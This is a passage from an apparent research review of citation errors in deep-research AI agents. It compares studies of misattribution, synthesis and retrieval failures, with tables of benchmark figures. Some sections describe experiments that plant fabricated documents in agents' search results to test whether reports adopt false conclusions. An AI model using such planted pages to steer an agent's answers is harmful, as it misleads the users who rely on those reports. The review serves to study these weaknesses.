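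The chain also did little to correct mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third round, the false name remained after the sixth in 83–100% of the small model's chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message contradicted the name, so the model had no way to detect the change. The researcher and orchestrator in the Space Force example were in much the same position, unless they went back to the original articles.

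Unsupported claims can also gain more unsupported details as models pass them on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) started with claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each of five models in a chain then wrote a "concise verified summary" for the next, without any new evidence. When the same model filled all five positions, the share of outputs that kept the original meaning fell from 74.7% after the first step to 62.7% after the fifth, while the share of details without support rose from 21% to 31%.

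In a chain of five different models, the original meaning survived in 93.5% of outputs after the first step and 31.3% after the fifth, while unsupported details rose from 6% to 59%. More than half of the loss in meaning occurred at the fourth step, which Mistral 7B performed. Because Mistral always came fourth, Cao and Dou cannot say whether the model or its position caused the loss. All their models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to systems that use GPT-5.

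### How reliable are the labels?

Hirsch and colleagues had people repeat the test on 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two graduate students labeled each sentence independently, choosing among the four errors, "no issues" and "no citation needed", and a third settled any disagreement. The final human label matched the method's label for 76% of the sentences.

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 between the method and the final human labels and 0.71 between the two students. The method therefore agreed with people only somewhat less than the students agreed with each other. Tracing also depends on the choice of supporting passages, which determines the component the method tests next. In choosing these passages, people and the method agreed on 75% of the relevant sentences.

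With 50 sentences, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63% to 86%. Some disagreements would be harmless, since confusing "uncited output" with "insufficient citations" still traces the error to the same component. A larger problem is that the students checked only sentences from final reports, so the check covers the orchestrator's work but not the error rates of 62.0% for the searcher's summaries and 70.8% for the researcher's notes. The method also skips tables, where research reports often put their numbers.

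Even so, testing one component at a time is probably more reliable than giving a model the whole trace and asking where it went wrong. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tried the latter with 13 models on 693 traces from seven agent frameworks. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *y* ≠ *y*\* and *y*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *y*\* }

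In this formula, *y* is the agent's answer, *y*\* is the correct answer, and *y*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the answer the agent would have given if step *t* had been correct. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right step in 41.1% of the traces with an error, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% in traces of up to five steps to 23.9% in those with 11 or more. Liu and colleagues had removed traces on which four models agreed, so ordinary traces may be easier. The task was also hard for people, who initially agreed on whether a trace contained an error 98.9% of the time but on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time.

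The two definitions of responsibility can also attribute the same error to different components. When the orchestrator relied on an uncited note, Hirsch and colleagues attributed the error to the orchestrator. The rule in *AgentHallu* would attribute it to the researcher if a citation in the note would have led to a properly cited report. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that evaluators should not assume a single definite source of error. This case supports that view because repairing either component could have prevented the error.

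### Do other studies of traces agree?

In the largest comparable study, *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found that errors were most likely in the later stages. They collected 2,790 traces by running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks, then divided each trace into segments by purpose, such as searching or comparing candidates. Language models proposed which segments contained a harmful error, and human experts made the final decision. Errors appeared in 2.9% of retrieval segments, 60.5% of those where the agent chose an answer, and 51.8% of those where it wrote the final response.

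Different definitions of error explain part of this contrast. Wang and colleagues do not count a failed search as an error in itself, but they do count a segment that relies on an earlier mistake. If an agent settles on the wrong candidate and repeats it in its answer, they would count two faulty segments, whereas Hirsch and colleagues would look only for where the error began. The high error rates at the end of a run therefore include errors carried over from earlier segments.

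One trace shows how an early choice affects later steps. The agent had to identify a snooker match from a list of conditions, including the year the losing player turned professional. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the conditions, then looked up the year for the winner, Zhao Xintong, instead of the loser. In later searches, it tried to confirm details about the referee rather than consider other matches. Most of the simpler automated methods flagged the confusion of winner and loser but missed the earlier mistake of choosing a match too soon. The best method found the first error in only 24.1% of 1,000 test traces.

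*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* appears to contradict the emphasis on late steps. It examined six deep-research systems on 100 tasks chosen because they tended to produce hallucinations, and linked two errors whenever the later one seemed to follow from the earlier one. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's open-source system had more of its problems late in the run.

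These results answer a different question from Hirsch and colleagues' tracing. An early error has more steps left in which to cause others, so the errors that spread would tend to be early ones even if errors were distributed evenly across the run. The study also found that only 0.2–1.8% of planned actions, depending on the system, rested on an earlier hallucination. An early mistake can still have many consequences, but most of the unsupported sentences in AI-Q's reports contained a new error that the orchestrator introduced when writing them.

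## Does more searching make answers better supported?

More searching should reduce retrieval errors, because the system is more likely to find the page it needs. But it also gives the model more text to combine, and so more chances to make synthesis errors. Which effect seems stronger depends partly on whether an evaluator measures the share of claims that are supported or the share of the user's question that the answer covers.

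### Working links, missing facts

*Cited but Not Verified*, which researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers published in May 2026, measures the share of claims with support. The researchers gave 14 language models a web search tool and had them write research reports with citations. A program split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages. Each pair of a sentence and a page then went through three checks:

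1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page relevant? An LLM judge decides whether it deals with the same topic as the sentence.
3. Do the facts match? An LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, lacks the facts or leaves the judge uncertain.

The paper calls the third result "factual accuracy", but the check measures support, because it compares the sentence only with the cited page.

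| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Facts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
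| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the facts matched the cited page in only 39–77% of cases. Only one of GPT-5.4's links failed to open in 2,159 checks, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A reader who opened the links and skimmed the pages would notice little wrong. The checks don't distinguish synthesis errors from retrieval errors.

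The other three models, which are open-weight, produced a cited report for only 17–40% of the questions, so their percentages are based on few reports. The paper lists 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% fit 30 questions per model, not 130.

The researchers suggest that models that cite more are less accurate, and GPT-5 Mini, with 1,272 cited sentences, had the lowest score of the 11 models. Other evidence is mixed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Gemini's deep-research system gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%, less than the 4.8% average for ordinary search models, which gave 3 to 24 links per question. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of searching because the models differ in too many other ways.

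### From 2 to 150 tool calls

The researchers therefore also varied how much the same model searched. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls and repeated the three checks. The table gives the share of citations for which the facts matched.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
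| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, an average of 42 points. The paper gives this as "42%", but the average fall was 53% relative to the starting values. At every limit, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were relevant. The researchers conclude that models keep finding suitable pages but are overloaded with information when they have to combine so many.

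Claude's gradual decline fits this explanation better than GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls and 21 between 100 and 150, but only 9 between 10 and 100. If the volume of text were the main cause, the fall would probably be steadier.

Some of the jumps could be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many citations it checked at each limit, but the percentages are compatible with small samples. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at 2 calls could be 11 out of 14 citations or 22 out of 28. With 14 independent citations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Even 52% is far above 16.7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the entire fall.

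The results also differ from those of the main test, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than at any of the seven limits, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at every limit except 2. Something other than the limit, such as the choice of questions, must have affected the scores by several points.

The scoring method could also exaggerate the decline. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation. If a model opens a paragraph with two sentences of its own analysis and then cites a page for a figure in the third, the program treats all three sentences as citing that page. More searching may lead to longer reports with more such passages, which would lower the score even if the model cited every figure correctly.

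The judge also checks each page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it fails against both. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out the same limitation in DeepResearch Bench's citation score. Reports based on many sources probably contain more of these sentences, so this problem could also grow with more searching.

Truncation is a less likely explanation for the decline. The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, and the paper doesn't specify whether the same limit applied when facts were checked. If it did, the judge would have missed any fact further down the page. That would lower the scores for runs of every length, but it would produce a decline only if longer runs relied more on long pages.

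The experiment is reasonable evidence that a smaller share of citations supports the text when these two models are allowed to search more. It is weak evidence that overload is the cause, because it did not vary how much text the models read separately from the number and difficulty of the claims they made. A model allowed 150 tool calls may attempt a broader argument than one allowed two, which may only repeat what it has just read.

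Another possible cause is that a model reads less of each page when it has more pages to read. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write briefs on 63 research questions and varied how much of each source it saw. When the model saw 1,500 characters per source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58% with papers found by search, and from 37% to 58% with an ideal set of papers. The briefs cited about 40% of the relevant papers with search and about 60% with the ideal set, however much of each paper the model saw.

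In this experiment, how well the sources supported the answers depended on how much of each source the model read, while coverage depended on which sources it had. If larger systems behave similarly, answers based only on snippets from a hundred searches could be less well supported than answers based on whole pages from ten searches.

### What longer runs gain

In *Mind2Web 2*'s tests, systems that ran longer completed more of their tasks. Grok DeepSearch averaged 2.6 minutes and scored 40% for partial completion, while Grok DeeperSearch averaged 5.7 minutes and scored 52%. Perplexity Pro Search scored 28% in less than a minute, and Perplexity Deep Research scored 42% in 5.7 minutes.

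Taking more time did not guarantee a higher score. OpenAI Operator took 9.7 minutes and Hugging Face Open Deep Research took 13.7, but both scored 26%, the same as ChatGPT Search, which took less than a minute. Longer answers did not guarantee a higher score either. Gemini Deep Research averaged 3,357 words and scored 45%, while OpenAI Deep Research scored 54% with 559 words.

A required fact earns credit in these scores only if a cited page supports it, so the longer runs by Grok and Perplexity produced more of the supported facts that the user had asked for. This can happen even if the share of claims that are supported falls.

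Suppose a user asks for the prices of ten bicycles. After a short search, a system gives four prices, all supported. After a long search, it gives all ten prices, eight of them supported, and adds ten remarks about quality, two of them supported. The long search completes 80% of the task instead of 40%, but only half of its claims are supported, compared with all of them for the short search. *Mind2Web 2* would score the long search higher, and *Cited but Not Verified* would score the short one higher.

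In other comparisons, systems that searched more also tended to score higher. *LifeSearch* (2026) tested 12 systems on everyday and work-related questions and found a rank correlation of 0.76 between the number of steps a system took and its score. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37%. *SciExplore* (2026) found a similar pattern for scientific questions. But a stronger model may both search more and make better use of what it finds, so neither result shows that extra searches caused the higher scores.

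The gains are smaller when the same model searches more. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of hard questions about Korea, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches lowered one model's accuracy by 1 percentage point and raised another's by 4. GPT-5.5 made an average of 9.2 searches for questions it got wrong and 7.1 for those it got right, probably because hard questions take more searching. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that when the open-source agent GPT-Researcher searched more deeply, its accuracy at judging whether claims were correct went from 69.1% to 68.3%.

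Finding more pages helps little if the model doesn't open them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20 for two models that had received a wrong hint about the answer. The share of needed pages among the results rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the models didn't open needed pages any more often, and their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points.

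There is also some evidence against overload as a general explanation. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared several agents and found that accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the share of needed pages they had found (*r* = 0.99), but only weakly with how much text was in the model's context at the end of a run (*r* = 0.16). However, the study measured whether short answers were correct, and a model that can find one name in a long context may still have trouble attaching fifty citations to the right sentences.

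### Early and repeated evidence

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* examined which retrieved passages supported the claims that six deep-research systems wrote. The number of passages the systems used dropped sharply in the later stages of a run, even when the later pages were more relevant to the question. The researchers call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that the systems may neglect better information once they have their first findings.

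A less worrying explanation is that later searches find few new facts. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that the number of new facts per search fell rapidly over the first three searches, because agents tend to find the most important facts first. A page from a late search can be highly relevant and still contain nothing new. A system can ignore such a page without losing anything, unless the page corrects or qualifies an earlier one.

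*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* also reports that systems are more likely to use information that many pages repeat. The researchers grouped the retrieved passages by similar content. Among the most relevant groups in each run, the systems ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. All six systems showed this difference, which the researchers call "Homogeneity Bias".

Part or all of the difference may come from how they counted. They treat a group as used if the system used any passage in it, so a larger group has more chances to count. Suppose a system has a 16% chance of using any given passage, no matter how often other pages repeat the information. It would ignore 84% of groups with a single passage, but only 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, of groups with two. A gap of this size could therefore arise even if the system had no preference for repeated information.

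Such a preference would affect the accuracy of answers, because repetition is a poor sign of truth on the web. Twenty shops may copy the same wrong weight for a bicycle from one catalog, while only the manufacturer's page lists the correct weight.

### When a false page appears

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested the effect of order more directly by inserting the same false information at different points. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they had a model invent a specific false conclusion and write documents that supported it. One task asked how chemists should model an electric field around a catalyst. The false documents claimed that a new version of the program Gaussian had a setting that solved the problem and improved accuracy by at least 17.3%.

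The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each system with three models. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion, not those that merely mentioned it. Without the false documents, no report endorsed it. With one false document, 54.7% of reports did, and with five, the share was only slightly higher, at 58.3%.

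The timing made a much larger difference. In this part of the experiment, each run could include up to three false documents.

| When the false documents appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| In the last search, just before the final writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research can contradict an early false document or displace it. The difference between the systems fits this idea, because WebThinker condenses pages into notes and revises its draft section by section, so an early document has more chances to be dropped. This advantage was gone when the false documents appeared just before the final writing. But those late documents were also at the end of the last list of results, so the models may have given more weight to what they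 read last, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

This is compatible with the finding that systems use early evidence most, because early evidence can supply most of a report's content while a single late page changes its conclusion. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* counts how many passages from each stage end up in the claims, and most late passages may add little. The false documents in the other study gave a complete answer to the user's question, with precise figures that no other page contained. A system could adopt a page like that even if it ignored nearly all ordinary pages from its last searches.

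A more serious disagreement concerns the rank of a page in the search results. In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small artificial webs with thousands of articles in total and asked six OpenAI models questions that required searching these webs. In one condition, the top result of the first search was a false article tailored to the question's topic. All the other articles remained available, and the models could search without limit.

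| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. People who tried a small sample of the questions were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. GPT-5 hardly searched more when the article was present, averaging 6.6 tool calls compared with 6.5 without it, and the models remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

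Shah and Ozgur propose that models rely too much on the top result. But they tested the false article only in first place, so it might have done as much harm in fifth or tenth. Zhu and colleagues varied the rank and found almost no effect. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases with the documents at the top of the list and in 64.5% with them at the bottom. Rank could still matter for agents that open only the first few results. The evidence so far better supports the conclusion that a convincing false page does great harm once a system has retrieved it, wherever it appears in the list.

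Neither experiment measured unsupported claims. If a report cites the invented paper on Gaussian for a 17.3% improvement, the claim is untrue but supported, so it would pass all three checks in *Cited but Not Verified*. More searching helps against such a page only if the system finds contrary evidence and acts on it. GPT-5 had access to thousands of other articles and still answered most questions incorrectly.

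## How can an evaluator tell the two errors apart?

To find out why a claim is unsupported, an evaluator can ask three questions in order.

### Three questions

Let *c* be the claim, *C* the pages cited for it, *R* all the pages the system retrieved or cited, and *a* the correct statement of the fact that *c* is about. Let *S*(*P*, *x*) equal 1 if the pages in *P* together support the statement *x*, and 0 otherwise.

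1. Do the cited pages support the claim? If *S*(*C*, *c*) = 1, the claim is supported and the check ends.
2. Do the retrieved pages as a whole support it? If *S*(*R*, *c*) = 1, the claim is a misattribution.
3. Did the retrieved pages contain the correct information? If *S*(*R*, *a*) = 1, the system misstated or ignored it, which is a synthesis error. If *S*(*R*, *a*) = 0, the claim is a retrieval error.

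In the bicycle example, the answer of 2,290 euros fails the first two questions, and the result of the third depends on whether page A is in the trace.

Each question takes more evidence to answer than the one before. The first requires copies of the cited pages, preferably saved during the run, because a shop may change its prices the next day. The second requires the full trace. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* recommends that a trace record the queries, the ranked results, the version of each opened page, the exact passages that reached the model, the reason the run stopped and the final answer. The third also requires the right answer, or an expert who can recognize it in the retrieved pages.

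Other procedures start with the evidence. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) first checks whether the retrieved text was sufficient. If it was not, the error is a retrieval error, and the method checks the queries to find the cause. A sound query that found nothing suggests a fault in the search tool, while a query built on an invented name suggests a fault in the model that wrote it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule based on two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved text contained what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether that text supports the answer. The rule attributes an error to retrieval if context recall is low, whatever the faithfulness score, and to generation if recall is adequate but faithfulness is low. If both scores are adequate, a person checks whether the reference answer or the judge is wrong. In a simulation with 600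 wrong answers whose causes were known, the rule attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undecided, and agreed with the known cause in 91% of cases. Real errors are likely to have messier causes than simulated ones. The rule applies only to wrong answers, so it would never catch a correct price cited to the wrong link.

All these procedures depend on what "retrieved" means. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes an agent that answered "Faisal Mosque" when the correct answer was Taj-ul-Masajid. The agent's search results included three of the four pages known to contain the answer, but the agent opened only a page listing the world's largest mosques. The paper calls this a selection failure. A system can also retrieve a passage and then drop it before the model writes its answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented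 Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure.

It makes sense to record cases like these as "evidence ignored", a separate kind of synthesis error. In both, the search returned the right page, so neither is a retrieval error as defined here. But the relevant text never reached the model, so the model didn't misread it either.

### A report of 50 claims

Suppose a deep-research system writes a report on touring bicycles, and 50 of the report's claims need a citation. An evaluator who has the system's trace and knows the right answers gets these results.

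| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 36 |
| Misattribution | 4 |
| Synthesis error | 6 |
| Retrieval error | 3 |
| The cited page does not open | 1 |

If the evaluator counts the page that doesn't open as a failure, citation recall is 36 ÷ 50, or 72%. If the evaluator leaves out the claim that cites it, recall is 36 ÷ 49, or 73.5%. One such page makes little difference, but if there were ten and 36 claims were still supported, recall would be 72% by the first method and 90% by the second.

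The first figure is more useful to readers, who can't check a claim against a page they can't open. The second is fairer to the system if the page blocks the evaluator's software but opens normally in a reader's browser. An evaluator should report both figures and the number of pages that failed to open.

An evaluator without the trace would diagnose the same report differently. The annotators of *Mind2Web 2*, who saw only the answers and the cited pages, would probably have classified the four misattributions as retrieval errors. Suppose two of the six synthesis errors also cite a near-miss page, although the right page was in the trace. The annotators would then count four synthesis errors and nine retrieval errors, instead of six and three. A developer who relied on these figures would try to fix the search, which caused only 3 of the 13 known failures.

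An evaluator with the trace but without the right answers could do better, using the second question to identify the four misattributions. But the other nine claims would all count as fabrications, and the evaluator couldn't tell how many were synthesis errors.

### What a trace shows without the right answers

DeepHalluBench, the benchmark in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checks claims similarly. Most commercial products don't provide a structured trace, so the researchers reconstructed one from what each product displayed on its web page. They then split each run into claims, planned actions and the separate conditions in the user's request.

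The claim check has two rounds. In the first, a program compares each claim in the final report with its cited pages, and each claim in the intermediate notes with everything retrieved. It splits the pages into 15-sentence passages and selects up to five that resemble the claim. A small model trained to recognize whether one text implies another accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident that the passages support it. Otherwise, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides.

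In the second round, the program rechecks the claims that failed. For a cited claim, it searches all the retrieved pages to separate misattributions from fabrications. For a claim in the notes, it checks whether the claim follows from earlier claims that passed. This keeps it from counting remarks such as a reasonable plan for the next search as errors just because no web page contains them.

The grounding score combines the two errors:

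*H*(grounding) = (fabricated claims + misattributed claims) ÷ all claims

Three further scores describe other parts of the run. The noise score measures how much relevant evidence the system ignored. The program groups similar passages, ranks the groups by relevance and gives each ignored group a penalty:

penalty = *s* × *n* ÷ *r*

The penalty for each group of passages that the system ignores is *s* × *n* ÷ *r*, where *s* is the number of passages in the group, *r* is its rank by relevance and *n* is the number of lower-ranked groups that the system did use. If a system ignores the top-ranked group of three passages but uses four lower-ranked groups, the penalty is 3 × 4 ÷ 1 = 12. If the ignored group ranked sixth instead, the penalty would be 3 × 4 ÷ 6 = 2. The noise score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the largest possible sum.

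The intent score is the share of planned actions that depart from the user's request plus the share of the request's conditions that no action addressed. The propagation score is the share of planned actions that are based on an earlier hallucination.

The researchers tested the claim check on two collections of claims that people had already labeled. It was right for 95.2% of claims in FEVER, which uses Wikipedia, and 87.3% in SciFact-Open, which uses scientific abstracts. These claims are simpler than many in a research report. Two annotators also reviewed 20 complete runs, with about 8,800 items, and agreed well (Cohen's kappa 0.83). They found discrepancies in 71% of the reviewed items at first, 46% after one revision of the instructions and 4% after another. The researchers seem to have used the same 20 runs to revise the instructions and to test them, so the 4% may understate the true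 rate. The judge is also instructed to accept ambiguous claims, which would make the error rates too low.

The 100 questions are deliberately difficult. The researchers collected 322 candidates from *Mind2Web 2*, BrowseComp and a benchmark of research reports, ran two open-source agents on them, and kept the 25 from each source that produced the most hallucinations. They made each of the other 25 by changing a detail in an answerable question so that it had no correct answer. The table shows the results for six systems released in 2025.

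| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score (0 to 1) | Actions off the request | Conditions neglected | Actions based on a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
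| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Counting the two claim errors separately shows differences between systems that a single rate would not. About 22% of claims failed for each of Gemini, OpenAI and Perplexity, but OpenAI's failures were mostly fabrications and Perplexity's were mostly misattributions. For Salesforce's open-source system, a retrieved page supported two-thirds of the failed claims. These failure rates include claims in the notes, so subtracting a rate from 100% does not give the citation recall of the final reports.

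The table cannot show how many of the fabrications were retrieval errors. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* treats the search engine as an external source of information and studies only the errors the model makes when it plans or summarizes. In the bicycle example, a wrong price counts as a fabrication whether the search missed page A or found it and the system miscopied the figure. A poorly chosen query could raise the intent score, but no score separately measures how often a sensible query fails to find the page. The noise score doesn't measure this either, because a passage can be highly relevant without containing the answer.

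The 25 questions without an answer are a partial exception. If a system names an answer to one of them, the evaluator can rule out a synthesis error. With two attempts at each question, Gemini identified 0% of the 25 as unanswerable, Grok 8%, OpenAI 28%, Perplexity 32%, Qwen 72% and Salesforce 80%. But Qwen and Salesforce also failed to answer any of the 25 comparable questions that did have an answer, so they were not separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

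Testing a component against its own inputs, as Hirsch and colleagues did, also cannot show that a page is missing, because a page that never reached the component is not among those inputs.

### Collections with known evidence pages

On the live web, an evaluator often can't know whether a better page existed when the system searched. A fixed collection removes this uncertainty because every system searches the same saved pages, and people have already identified the ones that contain the evidence.

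In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for 830 BrowseComp questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported each clue in the question. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the supporting passages and looking for replacements for pages that gave too little support.

Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence pages, each of which supports at least one clue. Of these, an average of 2.9 are "gold" pages, which contain the final answer. A gold page can give the answer implicitly, for example by listing an author's seven publications when the question asks how many the author has written. The researchers also searched Google for parts of each question and added the results as distractors, about 76 per question. Many of these are probably near-miss pages. The collection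 contains 100,195 pages.

A fixed collection lets researchers change the search tool while keeping everything else the same. The table compares two search tools. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares vectors. In the last column, the model received all the evidence pages, so it did not have to search.

| Model (2025) | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Evidence supplied |
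|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not tested |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

The better search tool improved every model's accuracy and citations. The share of GPT-5's cited pages that were evidence pages rose from 71.8% to 83.4%, and Opus 4's rose from 35.1% to 58.9%. The models had the same instructions with both tools, so some of their poor citations must have come from poor search results.

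GPT-4.1 answered 64.6% of the questions wrongly when it had to search with the better tool, but only 6.5% with the evidence supplied. People checked the remaining errors and confirmed that the pages contained the answers, so the model had failed to use the evidence. A retrieval failure can also come from the model rather than the search tool. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the questions with the evidence supplied, but when it had to search, it averaged less than one search per question.

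Known evidence pages also make it possible to classify individual runs. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* did so for 4,980 runs by six open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus. With *G* as the set of gold pages that appeared in the agent's search results, the rule is:

- retrieval gap: the answer is wrong and *G* is empty
- utilization gap: the answer is wrong and *G* contains at least one page

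Retrieval gaps made up 52–64% of failures for five of the six agents and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. On the 366 questions where some agents found a gold page and others did not, agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not.

These shares include runs that ended without an answer, which can't contain an unsupported claim. Excluding those runs lowers the share of failures that were retrieval gaps from 57% to 39% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48% to 24% for Kimi K2.6. So when these two agents gave a wrong answer, the more common reason was that they misused a page they had found. Some utilization gaps are not real errors, though. Up to a fifth of an agent's wrong answers closely resembled the right one and probably failed because of their format.

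The rule can also overstate what the model saw. Search results in this study showed at most 512 tokens of a page, or a few hundred words. Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of the questions, no gold page contains the answer within its first 512 tokens. For those questions, a model that retrieved a gold page but didn't open it may not have seen the answer.

The balance between retrieval and synthesis errors depends heavily on the questions. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) classified each failed run by the first stage at which the agent could no longer recover. About 78% of failures on BrowseComp began with a wrong search direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Most GAIA runs that failed went wrong later, when the agent combined its evidence.

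The usefulness of a fixed collection depends on how completely its evidence pages are labeled. *RIVO* (2026) added 30,206 pages to BrowseComp-Plus, including evidence pages that people had newly verified. If a system found an unlabeled page with the right answer and then misread it, an evaluator applying the rule would record a retrieval gap even though the error was one of synthesis.

The collection is also tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged it nearly a hundredfold, to 9.8 million pages, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better search tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, though that tool still outperformed BM25. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the questions with 553 million documents collected independently of the benchmark.

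### Supplying the right page

When a system answers incorrectly after failing to retrieve the page it needed, it might have given a wrong answer even with that page. An evaluator can test this by supplying the page and running the question again. If the new answer is right, the missing page was probably the obstacle. If the answer is still wrong, better search alone would not have been enough.

How the evaluator supplies the page matters. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026) tested two methods on about 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions that the models had answered wrongly from memory. One method placed a gold page at the top of the first search results, and the other included the decisive passages in the model's instructions from the start. The table shows each method's accuracy gain over ordinary search, in percentage points.

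| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold page first in the results | +22 | +10 |
| Decisive passages supplied directly | +57 | +26 |

When the gold page was ranked first, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36–46% of runs. An evaluator who used this method alone might conclude that the models had misunderstood the page, when in most runs they hadn't opened it. Supplying the decisive passages directly avoids this problem. The researchers also supplied passages that didn't contain the answer, to check whether any extra text would help. Accuracy was 51 and 22 points higher with the decisive passages than with these, so the improvement came from their content.

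Even then, a rerun can fail because the model keeps searching instead of answering. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passages, Nemotron searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. Given the same passages without a search tool, it answered correctly 89% of the time, so it was able to use the evidence.

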